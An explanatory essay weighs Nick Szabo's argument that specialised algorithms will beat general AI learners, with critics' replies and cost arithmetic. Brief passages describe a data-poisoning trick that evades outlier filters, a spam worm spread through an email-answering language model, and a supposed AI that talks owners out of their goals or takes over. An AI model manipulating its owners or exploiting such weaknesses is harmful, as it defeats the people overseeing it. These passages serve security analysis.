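# Can a general learner beat a world full of specialised algorithms? The argument from specialisation against AGI

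## What is being compared: general learners, specialised algorithms and discovery

Most software that does something very well does only that one thing. A chess engine plays chess, a compiler turns the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Specialised algorithms like these are procedures, learned from data or written by hand, that fit one kind of task and are of little use outside it. A general learner can learn or solve tasks in many unrelated subjects without anyone redesigning it for each.

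Suppose a new general learner enters an economy that already has chess engines, compilers, protein predictors and millions of human experts who have spent their careers on even narrower problems. It can study chess, but the engines already play far better than any person. It can study proteins, but biologists have done that for generations and now have AlphaFold. Can it find anything that they have not? The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in 2011 and 2012 that it would find next to nothing, because general-purpose learning is far slower than learning by methods fitted to one subject. Others expect such a system to use the existing specialists as tools, or to build better ones. The two sides are often comparing different things, so the terms need defining first.

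### How a learner works and what it costs

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes in data and outputs another program. It is useful for tasks such as telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, where nobody can say exactly what the rules are. A typical learning algorithm starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, guesses the label of a photograph, measures how wrong the guess was, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many photographs. When training stops, the final numbers make up the trained model. Other learners work by search, which means trying candidate solutions until one fits. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) treats approximation and search as the field's two basic tools. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, used both.

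A learner is easily confused with what it produces. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes the process, in which researchers display intelligence by creating a chess program, from the artifact, which is the finished program. Producing a specialised program therefore takes working hours or computation.

A learner's prior knowledge, also called its inductive bias, is whatever it assumes or knows about a task before it sees the data. Every learner needs some. Suppose that medical records describe each patient by ten yes-or-no facts, and the task is to predict whether a treatment will work. There are 1,024 possible kinds of patient, and 2^1,024 possible rules for predicting which kinds the treatment will help. After the learner has seen records of 100 different kinds, 2^924 rules still fit all of them. For any kind of patient not yet in the records, exactly half of those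 rules predict success and half predict failure, so the records don't help a learner with no assumptions to predict the outcome.

If the learner assumes that just one of the ten facts decides the outcome, only twenty rules remain, since each fact can count for or against. Five well-chosen patients are then enough to identify the right rule. But if the outcome depends on two facts in combination, this learner will never find the rule, however many records it gets.

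Chollet proposes a measure for this. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and H(S | L) for the length of the shortest program that produces the same solution when it can draw on the learner L as it stood before training. The learner's prior knowledge of the task is then

(H(S) − H(S | L)) / H(S),

which runs from 0, when nothing in the learner helps, to 1, when the solution is already there. A finished chess engine would score close to 1 on chess and close to 0 on protein folding. Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical for real systems, so the formula is more useful for clear thinking than for bookkeeping. His practical point is that unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data lets an engineer "buy" any level of skill. A high score alone does not show how good the learner was.

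Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay for inference, which means running the model, every time someone uses it. If training costs T, each use costs r, and the model serves n uses, the average cost per use is T/n + r. A general model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, has a huge T but can spread it over a huge n. A purpose-built system, which engineers design or train for one task or field, usually has a smaller T and a smaller n.

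T is larger than the cost of training the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies first spend heavily on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that they never release. Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development computing in 2025, against $2.7 billion on inference. For the Chinese developer Z.ai the ratio was much higher, at $183 million against $9 million in the first half of that year. By Epoch AI's count in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models grows about 3.5 times a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls quickly, partly because, as Epoch AI explains, developers can train small, cheap models to imitate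 the reasoning of large ones.

### Degrees of generality, and what AGI means

How general a system is and how well it performs are separate. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) gives the examples of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

Generality also comes in degrees. An influential scale by Morris and colleagues grades performance in several steps but sorts systems only into narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality in levels too. A level 1 system masters a single task, such as one game, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo here. A level 2 system handles a family of related tasks, and their example is Waymo's self-driving car. A level 3 system handles several domains that require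 different abilities, which they judge the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 already did in 2022. A level 4 system handles most domains of human thought, and a level 5 system handles all of them.

Any such grading depends on which tasks the grader counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, warns that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim chooses the set.

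Universal intelligence lies beyond the top of the scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as the ability to do well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. This is a far stricter standard than general intelligence, and arguments against one do not automatically apply to the other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused the AI researcher Yann LeCun of confusing the two. In reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, accepts the distinction but denies that human intelligence meets either standard.

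Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a general learner at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter instead defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The lack of an agreed definition affects how people use the term in practice. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

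Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give a more exact definition in *A Definition of AGI*. They require an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, and explicitly exclude the combined skill of all such adults. They call this human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI". A system could meet this standard and still lose to the specialist in each subject, just as a well-educated adult does, so the arrival of AGI in this sense would not settle Szabo's question.

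### Three comparisons that the debate runs together

Some arguments compare an untrained general algorithm with a finished specialist. The purest example of such a general algorithm is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that would act optimally in any computable environment without prior knowledge specific to it. AIXI is a theoretical ideal because it is uncomputable, so no machine can run it. A modern chess engine would beat any untrained learner on the first day. The more useful question is how much data and computation the learner would need to catch up, and whether that amount is feasible. Under Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison, both systems must be able to learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill, and they must begin with similar prior knowledge. The better learner is then the one that needs less experience. Comparing an untrained algorithm with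 a finished engine violates the condition on prior knowledge. A fairer comparison would count the years that the engine's designers spent on it.

Other arguments compare a trained general model with a specialist. A frontier language model has already been trained on much of what people have written about chess and proteins, so its slow, expensive learning is done and its developers have paid T. The question is whether a broadly trained model is as good at a task as one trained only for that task, and how much each costs to run.

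A general model can also use specialist tools. A language model can call a chess engine, but so can a grandmaster, and if the model with an engine beats a grandmaster without one, the win shows the strength of the engine. The model should be compared with experts who have the same tools, because the result then depends on how well each side chooses a tool, queries it and uses the answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of a single underlying model "may vary hugely" with the tools and software around it.

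That effect can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar environments without telling them the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test software and 99.9% in OpenAI's own, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and carried forward a compressed record of what it had tried. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an essay in Chinese on what would count as AGI, accepts both scores as real. Wu argues that the lower score is closer to a measure of the model, while the higher one measures a complete system that engineers had tuned.

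The line between a model and its tools is not always clear. If a general model writes a chess engine in an afternoon and wins games with it, one could credit the wins to the specialised engine or to the general model that wrote it.

### What it means to beat a specialist

The plainest meaning of "beat" is to be best at a given task. Even this depends on what else is being compared. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs play much better.

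Carlsen nevertheless makes a living from chess, which suggests another meaning, earning more than one costs to run. A system can do this without being the best at anything if it is cheap enough or the best is busy elsewhere. Earning more than a model costs to run doesn't mean recovering the cost of making it. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, which was more than the $2.7 billion it spent on inference but much less than it spent on making and selling its models. Its total spending was $9.7 billion. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.286 billion and its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

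The most demanding meaning is discovery, which is finding a true result, method or design that no person or program had found before. A general learner must then go beyond everyone who has ever worked on the subject and all their software, so matching the best of them is not enough. Bennett includes discovery in the definition of AGI, as an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and perform useful experiments. He also explains that a learner that needs many examples will do worst at discovery, because there are by definition few examples of anything novel.

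A system can be worth paying for without discovering anything. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not have done himself, but did it faster, which is a gain in output. Another system might discover a new theorem at ruinous expense and be worse than existing software at everything else. Szabo's argument makes claims about both the marketplace and discovery, and evidence against one claim may not count against the other.

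### Why forecasts depend on the answer

If specialists keep the advantage, AI should affect different fields at different times, depending on how much data each field has and how many engineers work on it. A breakthrough in protein prediction would then be weak evidence of how soon AI will affect law or logistics. If general learners gain the advantage, an improvement in one model could affect many fields at about the same time, and a forecaster would do better to follow that model than to study the fields separately.

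Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar distinction between specialised and general systems when they discuss risk and jobs. Highly specialised systems can cause serious problems in their own domains but are unlikely to disrupt many sectors at once, whereas general ones may carry problems from one sector into another and displace a wider part of the workforce. They add that generality alone would not transform an economy. Economists who study general-purpose technologies also expect them to keep improving, spread through most industries and lead to further inventions.

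Forecasts also depend on what "beat" means. A general model that was never the best at anything, but cost a tenth as much as an expert, could change employment a great deal and science rather little. A model that made real discoveries at a million dollars each might do the opposite.

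## The case that specialised algorithms win

Nick Szabo worked on early ideas for digital money and writes about law, economics and the history of technology on his blog, Unenumerated. In January 2011 he argued there against the idea of the Singularity, a future moment when machines that improve themselves become so capable that nobody can predict what follows. He accepted that computers have helped engineers design better computers since the first compilers, and he thought progress could be very fast for a while before physical limits slowed it. But he thought the forecast relied on a "general" intelligence that made no economic sense.

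His fullest version of the argument is in the comments beneath the post, in a reply to the writer Gwern. In 2012 he took it up again on the forum LessWrong, where he posted as nickLW and admitted that his main reason was "partly buried in the comments". He never numbered his premises, but they come to this:

1. Division of labour makes narrow machines cheaper and better than general ones.
2. Learning without prior knowledge of a subject is exponentially slower than learning by methods fitted to it.
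3. A newcomer can observe or simulate only a tiny part of the world.
4. Machine learning needs accurate simulations of its subject, and few subjects have them.
5. By the time anyone builds an AGI, specialised software will already do nearly all intellectual work.
6. Choosing the right algorithm is itself a specialty, and markets decide which choosers survive.

Szabo concludes that an AGI would, with astronomical luck, add one or a handful of new algorithms to the quadrillions already running in the economy. The AGI would then be one more "hyperspecialised" computation, his word for an algorithm fitted to very narrow conditions.

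### Why narrow machines should do better

At the start of the twentieth century, people took skill at mental arithmetic as a sign of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for each one done in somebody's head, and Szabo observes that this rarely bothers anyone. Engineers later automated Boolean logic, accounting formulas, linear algebra and typesetting. Each had its own period of rapid growth, but Szabo thinks none was a step towards general intelligence. He expects the pattern to continue because specialisation brings large gains throughout the economy, as Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek argued. He thinks specialised machines would easily beat a general intelligence in the marketplace if somebody built one.

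Szabo argues that people are not general learners either, even though one person can learn to cook, drive and practise law. A child starts with many special-purpose abilities that its genes help to build, then learns more from parents, school and work, becoming less like other people as it does so. Most of what it learns is knowledge that somebody else already had. He thinks people discover rules from raw data only in particular contexts for which they have specialised methods, as children do when they learn a language from examples.

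That reply makes Szabo's conclusion narrower than it first appears. If a person is a large bundle of special-purpose techniques, a machine could be one too, and with a big enough bundle it would be an AGI in the sense used here. His argument works best against a learner with no head start in any subject, which is closer to universal intelligence.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues along similar lines in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that one mind can have more of than another. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet it is worse than people at most other things. Kelly also applies the engineering rule that no design can be the best in every respect: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions." A general AI would be like a Swiss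 army knife, adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. He points out that machines as a class can already beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

The rule is convincing when both designs have the same resources. Someone with a small piece of steel can make a good knife or a good pair of scissors, but will get a worse knife by trying to make both. A general model may have thousands of times the computing power of the specialist it competes with, so it could be much less efficient and still do the job better. The argument depends on how much skill at one task an AI loses by learning another, which Kelly doesn't measure.

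### Why a newcomer would learn so little

Szabo told Gwern that an AGI would have only its general method, while hundreds of thousands of people, supported by billions more, had already invented efficient methods for an enormous variety of special conditions. His model of such a learner is AIXI, the theoretical universal agent. He says that even its time-limited version needs time exponential in the size of the environment it studies.

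In the earlier example of the medical records, if each record lists thirty facts instead of ten, a learner with no assumptions has to see about a billion kinds of patient instead of 1,024. A learner that correctly assumes that one fact decides the answer needs only one more patient than before.

The AGI would also have little to learn from. It could study only the conditions it could sense or simulate, and it could control only the machines that somebody had given it the right to control. Suppose, for illustration, that it can observe a thousandth of the conditions that matter to the economy and learns a thousandth of what there is to know about those. It then knows a millionth of what there is to know about the economy, and specialists probably discovered most of that years ago.

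Szabo's point about simulations comes from his own work with evolutionary algorithms. These programs make random changes to a set of candidate designs, score each design, and breed the next generation from the best ones. To evolve an electric circuit, a programmer needs a scoring procedure that predicts how real circuits behave. This is feasible for circuits and planetary orbits, and Szabo notes that a computer with a suitable algorithm could rediscover Kepler's laws from orbital data in seconds. But for most of the real world, simulations leave out too much for the results to be useful. John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs), had worked on it for about twenty years and, by Szabo's estimate, had discovered about twenty useful inventions, mostly in electronics.

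Szabo uses the same point against runaway self-improvement. Suppose a genetic program is used to evolve a better genetic program. It must score each candidate by how well it would perform in future, which nobody can find out without running it, so no shortcut can speed up the process. He adds that evolutionary algorithms tend to find the easy improvements early, and each further gain then takes exponentially more work.

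Kelly extends this to science as a whole. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress is slow only because people are not intelligent enough. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything that biologists have published, he argues, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Simulations can help researchers pick the promising ones. But a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it omits something, and researchers have to check what it omits against the real process, which they cannot speed up. Kelly accepts that AI will make discovery significantly faster but denies that it will make it instant.

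Kelly's point about experiments still holds for biology, but Szabo's premise about simulations now looks weak. In 2011, based on the learning methods he knew, Szabo thought that almost all stored human knowledge, including Wikipedia, was nearly meaningless to a computer. Developers have since used other methods to train language models on that kind of text. A model can learn a good deal of chemistry or law from what people have written about it, without a simulation of molecules or courts.

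### Who arrives first, and who chooses the algorithms

Szabo's forecast also depends on the order of events. He expected specialised software to be doing more than 99.999% of the difficult intellectual work before anybody built an AGI. By then, people would have moved into jobs where customers want a human, such as sport and nail salons. This would happen gradually, as it has since adding machines began to replace mental arithmetic, with no single moment when large numbers of people became obsolete.

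Szabo thought that copying a human brain into a computer, one way AGI could arrive early, would probably never be practical. He built on an argument by the writer Timothy B. Lee. Engineers design computers in layers so that other engineers can understand them, so a programmer can reproduce what a machine does without copying every transistor. Brains did not have to be understandable to evolve, so they may have no layer that can be copied without the detail beneath it. A working copy might then have to include an unmanageable amount of that detail.

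A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Nick Szabo* objected that somebody might invent AGI by another route before any of these changes took place. Szabo answered that economists had observed the benefits of specialisation at length, and that computer scientists had long experience of comparing specialised algorithms with general ones. Neither observation is strong evidence about timing. General models such as GPT-6 Astra, whether or not they count as AGI, have arrived while people still do most of the world's paid intellectual work, rather than in the fully automated economy that Szabo had in mind. In many occupations, there is no specialised program that could take over.

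Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that even in that economy an AGI might not need to learn everything for itself, because it could choose or invent the right specialised algorithm for each job. Szabo, writing as nickLW, replied, "Skill at making such choices is itself a specialty". Someone who knows which method to use for scheduling aircraft may not know which to use for reading X-rays. As the software economy grows, he expected programs that choose other programs to become as varied and narrow as the programs they choose. Buyers and sellers in many markets, rather than a single mind, would choose among those programs, as they do now, without any of them understanding the whole. In that sense, Szabo wrote, the Singularity had happened long ago.

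Szabo was less certain of this than his tone suggests. He told the forum that he was far more confident in his view than in the view that AGI is important, but that this "isn't anywhere close to saying that I am highly confident in it". Years later a reader asked in a comment on the original post whether Google DeepMind's advances had changed his mind, and he did not reply there.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

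Szabo's argument depends on the claim that general learning is far slower than specialised learning. If a general learner needed only twice as much data as a specialist, it would soon catch up in one subject and could move on to the next. The claim also has to be true of the trained models that companies sell, which, unlike Szabo's newcomer, do not start from nothing.

His argument also requires choosing algorithms to be a specialty. If one system can choose well across many subjects, it can use other people's specialists and learn little about the subjects themselves. The argument also requires specialists to be at work already wherever there is something valuable to find, because even a slow learner can make discoveries in a field that nobody has entered. Those specialists could be human experts, so the conclusion doesn't require the forecast that software will do nearly everything first.

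The other premises matter less. Division of labour is a good reason to expect plenty of cheap, skilled specialists, but Szabo could point to those specialists without explaining how they came about. Each specialist also sees only a tiny part of the world, so an AGI's narrow view is a handicap only if the AGI also learns more slowly from what it sees. The shortage of good simulations holds back a purpose-built drug-design system about as much as a general one, so it is a reason to expect slow progress from AI of every kind.

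### What Szabo infers about risk

If an AGI would be uncompetitive "in the market or in war", as Szabo put it, specialised software would already have posed any threat the AGI could pose, and on a much larger scale. A program built only to break into computers would do it better than a general intelligence, and long before the general intelligence thought of it. Writing as nickLW, Szabo said that the robot apocalypse "is arriving one algorithm at a time", so people can watch it happen and deal with each problem as it comes up.

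This was part of Szabo's wider complaint about what he called Pascal's scams, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is worth a bet. A Pascal's scam is an appeal to hope for or worry about an enormous outcome whose low probability is estimated from poor evidence. He gave asteroid strikes as an example of an unlikely disaster that is probably not a scam. Astronomers can calculate the odds from orbits and refine them with better observations, and engineers can simulate and test ways to prevent a collision. He thought specialised software could meet the same standards, because it already exists and anyone can study it, but AGI could not.

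Szabo concluded that computer security was the useful thing to study. Some encryption relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, which nobody has proved, encryption built on them will keep out any attacker, however intelligent it is and whatever it wants. Szabo hoped that engineers could make ordinary software equally secure. Owners would then keep control of their machines, and people who lost their jobs to software could live on the profits from shares, unlike the horses replaced by engines, which he noted had owned nothing.

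Wei Dai (2012), in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, doubted that this would be enough. Outside cryptography, attackers seemed to have a lasting advantage over defenders, and even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which were written specifically for security, had contained serious flaws. An AI might also use a convincing but false argument to talk an owner into giving up their goals, and security measures would not prevent that. Szabo replied that law was the other important thing to study, because millions of intelligent people had developed it over more than a thousand years and tested it every day on people with conflicting values. Another commenter pointed out that the financial industry frequently outmanoeuvres its regulators, and that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong.

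Szabo's conclusion about competition also doesn't fully support his conclusion about danger. One reader of his blog observed that if specialised programs make most human work obsolete, the result may not differ much from what believers in the Singularity expect. The case for specialised programs doesn't show that they will arrive slowly enough for people to handle them one by one. A computer virus, for example, is highly specialised and can spread around the world in hours.

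### A security case for building specialised systems

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) share Szabo's interest in security, but they argue largely about which kind of system people ought to build, whereas Szabo forecasts which kind will win. They also claim that specialisation makes firms more competitive. They define a system as general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of different tasks. By this definition, a recommendation algorithm with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained model) is specialised as long as it only offers recommendations.

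Their first concern is poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data. The main defence is to remove outliers, examples unlike the rest. This becomes harder as the number of dimensions, d, increases, because honest data spread out. If each of d measurements varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a typical honest example lies about √d from the centre. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples can place them all at that distance in the same direction, and a filter that checks only distance will not remove them. They then shift the average by about 0.01 × √d, which is 0.1 for a hundred dimensions and 10 for a million. More sophisticated filters do better but need more computation.

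That argument is about a model's size, and by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition a specialised system can be enormous. Another of their arguments is about generality. To be good at many tasks, a model has to learn from very mixed data, which usually means large collections of web pages, some from dubious sources. A filter can easily spot a strange entry in a database of chest X-rays, but almost anything looks normal in a collection that contains recipes, court judgments, jokes and computer code.

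They also argue from how engineers build complicated systems. Engineers usually divide a system into modules, each with a clearly defined job, so that they can test one without understanding all the others. SHA-256, for example, only turns files into short digital fingerprints. Because its job is so narrow, cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly, and it is now part of virtually every large software system. Engineers can also give a narrow module only the access it needs. A translation model can run without access to the webcam or the internet, which limits the damage if somebody hacks it. By contrast, researchers have shown that attackers can spread a spam worm through a language model that sends email replies on its own.

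Correct behaviour is also easier to define in advance for a narrow job. Szabo suggested something similar on LessWrong when he recommended studying postconditions, which are statements that must be true when a program finishes. For a sorting program, the postcondition is that the list is in order and contains the same items as before. He imagined a world in which computers always check such conditions and other software ignores the output of any program that fails them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want to go further where possible and prove that a program is correct before anyone runs it. They complain that machine learning has mostly done without such proofs, and suggest this may be why developers call a language model's bugs "hallucinations".

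They admit that many tasks resist exact specification. Some are too complicated. The EU's AI Act, for example, is 144 pages long and still nowhere near precise enough for a computer to check. For others, such as moderating hate speech, people disagree on the right answer. Narrowing the system doesn't solve this, since a program that only moderates hate speech is already very narrow. For these cases they suggest specifying who decides and how, as a constitution does for laws. They also warn that designers can take specialisation too far, and ask who or what should define each small algorithm's specialty, which Szabo would leave to markets.

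The same paper gives reasons to doubt that markets will favour specialists. Software companies gain from selling connected products, such as Microsoft's 365 suite, because each one makes the others more useful to customers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also say that lobbying by AI companies left the AI Act stricter on some specialised models than on general ones, which they compare to letting a general practitioner operate on an eye with fewer restrictions than an eye surgeon. Companies may therefore keep building general systems even where specialised ones would be safer.

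## The case that a general learner wins by using and making specialists

Szabo's critics mostly accepted that a specialised algorithm will beat a general one at its own job, but they doubted that this settles which wins overall, because a general learner can use the specialised algorithm too. Some replied beneath his original blog post, and others in the 2012 LessWrong thread *[LINK] Nick Szabo*. Szabo answered several of them.

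### A newcomer only has to pay its way

Gwern first objected that a learner like AIXI becomes more specialised as its observations rule out possible environments. When Szabo replied that it would still learn only a tiny part of a tiny part of the world, Gwern answered that it only had to earn more than it consumed, not be better than every human. He thought AIXI-MC, a cut-down version of AIXI that a real computer can run, might already be good enough for paid work such as breaking CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs.

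Gwern also saw no reason why a general learner couldn't use tools the way people use computers, and eventually use them better. People understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside a computer, and a few simple equations can outperform people at many tasks. They still get good results with computers, presumably by running a program and seeing whether it seems to have worked.

Szabo replied that it would be "astronomically hard" for such a learner to cover its costs. He said a program written to break CAPTCHAs would do it vastly better than a general one, so nobody would pay for the general one. He also denied that people are general learners.

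Szabo is right about anyone who needs a million CAPTCHAs solved. But his answer assumes that somebody has already written the specialised program, and for many jobs nobody has. Suppose an insurance firm wants to sort an unusual kind of letter. A specialised program would cost $50,000 to develop and one cent per letter to run. A general model costs a dollar per letter, a hundred times as much. By the earlier formula for average cost, T/n + r, the specialised program is cheaper only if

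50,000/n + 0.01 < 1,

which means more than about 50,500 letters. A firm with 2,000 letters would pay $2,000 for the general model and $50,020 for the specialised program. These prices are invented, but they show how a general learner can be far less efficient than a specialist and still find work in an economy full of specialists. Many jobs come up too rarely for anyone to automate them separately.

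Customers may also pay for breadth itself. One reader of Szabo's blog pointed out that Google wanted to answer any question a user might ask, and that people would want such a service no matter how many specialised programs they already had.

### Making the specialist when none exists

Wei Dai also saw missing specialists as a problem, so he wanted an AGI that could invent algorithms as well as choose them. He wrote that general algorithms may be less efficient than specialised ones, but specialised ones are hard to invent, so there often isn't one. He thought this also explained how evolution could have produced general-purpose humans.

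He added that somebody still needs to choose among specialised algorithms and fill the gaps. If a person does this, an AI smarter than that person will probably do it better. A general AI therefore competes with both the specialised programs and the people who manage them, and the people may be the weaker part.

Suppose the general model in the insurance example can write the sorting program for $500. The program then becomes the cheaper option at about 505 letters instead of 50,500. The model can read small batches itself and, for large ones, write programs that run at a cent per letter. Szabo's division of labour still operates, but one system now divides the work.

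Szabo again answered that choosing algorithms is itself a specialty. In another comment, nickLW said that by the time anyone builds an AGI, it will be inferior to existing algorithms at "any kind of learning or choice", including the choice of algorithms. This addresses choosing algorithms, but it is a much weaker reply to the claim that a general learner could invent them. If a job is too rare for anyone to have written a program for it, probably nobody has written a program that specialises in inventing one either. Wei Dai complained that Szabo had not responded to this argument.

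Wei Dai's reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that the general AI is good at inventing algorithms. If the AI has to invent them by searching blindly through every possible program, Szabo's point about slow learning applies to that search. The insurance program is easier to write because the AI can adapt known methods. So the reply works well for routine jobs that nobody has bothered to automate, but less well for discoveries that specialists have tried and failed to make.

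The blog essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kevin Kelly, who compared a general AI to a Swiss army knife, and to Erik Hoel, who developed Kelly's point. Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, where pushing one up usually pulls others down. The essay objects that in most people these abilities rise and fall together, and that clear trade-offs appear mainly in extreme cases such as savants. Where abilities do conflict, a machine might turn one off for a particular job and turn it on again afterwards, which a person whose good memory gets in the way of creative thinking cannot do.

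The essay admits that this kind of control would be hard to build, and it doesn't measure how much a general system would lose without it. But Kelly's comparison to a Swiss army knife has a simpler weakness. The knife is worse than separate tools because its blades have to share one handle, whereas a program that calls a chess engine can use the complete engine.

### The human economy as a general process

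Another commenter in the thread thought Szabo had stated his main reason too broadly. People write and use the world's specialised programs, so the human economy as a whole can do anything those programs can. The commenter called this an "existence proof" that a general process can include all its specialised tools and compete at least as well as they do. Szabo could reasonably claim only that people are unlikely to build a piece of software that good.

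The commenter supported this with a thought experiment about the part of running an economy that happens only in people's heads and conversations, which no software can yet replace. In it, engineers come to understand this part and reproduce it on a computer. They give the system money and an education to get it through its early mistakes, and it is as good at improving its own design as they were at creating it. The system then directs some share of the economy while people direct the rest.

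If the software's share grows, a general algorithm has beaten every specialised algorithm available. If it shrinks, computers must be worse than brains at this work, for a reason Szabo hasn't given. The commenter expected computers to have the advantage, because engineers can redesign software for higher performance much more easily than they can redesign a brain.

Szabo didn't answer this comment in the thread, but his view of markets suggests a possible reply. The economy's knowledge is spread across millions of specialists who coordinate through prices, so the economy's success is also evidence for specialisation. Software that reproduced this system would be more like a society than a single general learner.

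That weakens the "existence proof", though perhaps not by much. A software society could consist of copies of one trained model, each doing different work. A developer can copy a model in minutes, whereas human specialists each need decades of training. Calling the result one general learner or many specialists would then be largely a choice of words.

A commenter also asked whether Szabo's real objection was that only a designer as clever as the market could build an AI that clever. Szabo did not take this up, and it would have been a weak objection, because the people who designed AlphaGo could not have beaten it at Go.

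### Whether AGI comes before or after the specialists

Several of these replies matter only if there is still work for a general learner when it arrives. Wei Dai asked Szabo to imagine that people still do many jobs because nobody has invented the algorithms to replace them, and that someone then creates an AGI, such as a computer copy of the mathematician John von Neumann that thinks ten times as fast as a human. In Dai's scenario, the outcome ranges from many people suddenly losing their jobs to the AI or its makers taking over the world.

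One participant doubted that anyone could scan a brain in enough detail. Wei Dai replied that this was a separate argument, because Szabo's case was supposed to hold even if AGI was feasible. Another participant suggested that engineers who understood brains in general could, without scanning one, build an artificial brain with the abilities of a baby, bring it up, and then copy the adult. If this worked, the general learner would need its slow education only once.

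Szabo relied on his forecast that software would already have taken nearly every job. Vladimir Nesov, who had objected that AGI might come early, asked what evidence supported such a detailed prediction. In the discussion below *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, another commenter doubted that the future would be "all narrow AI, all the time", because human generality is so economically valuable.

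Evidence from 2026 favours the critics on timing, if work is measured by pay. Szabo's prediction was about jobs, so pay is a better measure than a count of tasks. If each addition counted as a piece of intellectual work, machines would have passed his figure of 99.999% long ago. American employers pay over $7.5 trillion in wages and benefits every six months, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 0.2% of that. Revenue understates how much work the models do, because they are cheap. But even if every dollar spent on them replaced $20 of American pay, they would have replaced about 4% of it.

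Szabo could still be right about the order of events if today's general models fall well short of AGI and AGI itself is many decades away. But he also argued that general systems would be uncompetitive, and companies already pay billions of dollars for them.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Szabo appealed to computer scientists' long experience of comparing specialised algorithms with general ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error with rewards), drew a different lesson from that experience. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that can use increasing computation have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin.

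In Sutton's explanation, researchers who write their own knowledge into a program, such as rules of chess strategy, see it improve at once, which is satisfying. Then the improvement levels off, and the rules often make the program too complicated to benefit fully from faster computers. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper. Search and learning overtake the hand-written rules because they improve as researchers give them more computation.

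One of his examples is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using massive search. This disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed a similar pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers wrote procedures for finding edges and other features until neural networks learned better ones from examples.

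But a general method is not the same as a general learner. Deep Blue could only play chess, using chips designed for the game and thousands of features its designers had chosen. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but Google DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Sutton's history mostly shows that general methods can produce better specialists than people can write by hand. Szabo could accept much of this, since the evolutionary algorithms he worked with were general methods too.

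Szabo and Sutton differ over how far computation can make up for missing knowledge. In the medical records example, each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible kinds of patient. A computer a thousand times as fast could therefore handle only about ten more facts if it had to check every combination, so Szabo is right about a learner with no assumptions. But the methods in Sutton's examples all have some built-in assumptions. Many image-recognition networks, for instance, are designed on the assumption that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph. Sutton's history suggests that a few broad assumptions can be enough, given a lot of computation and data.

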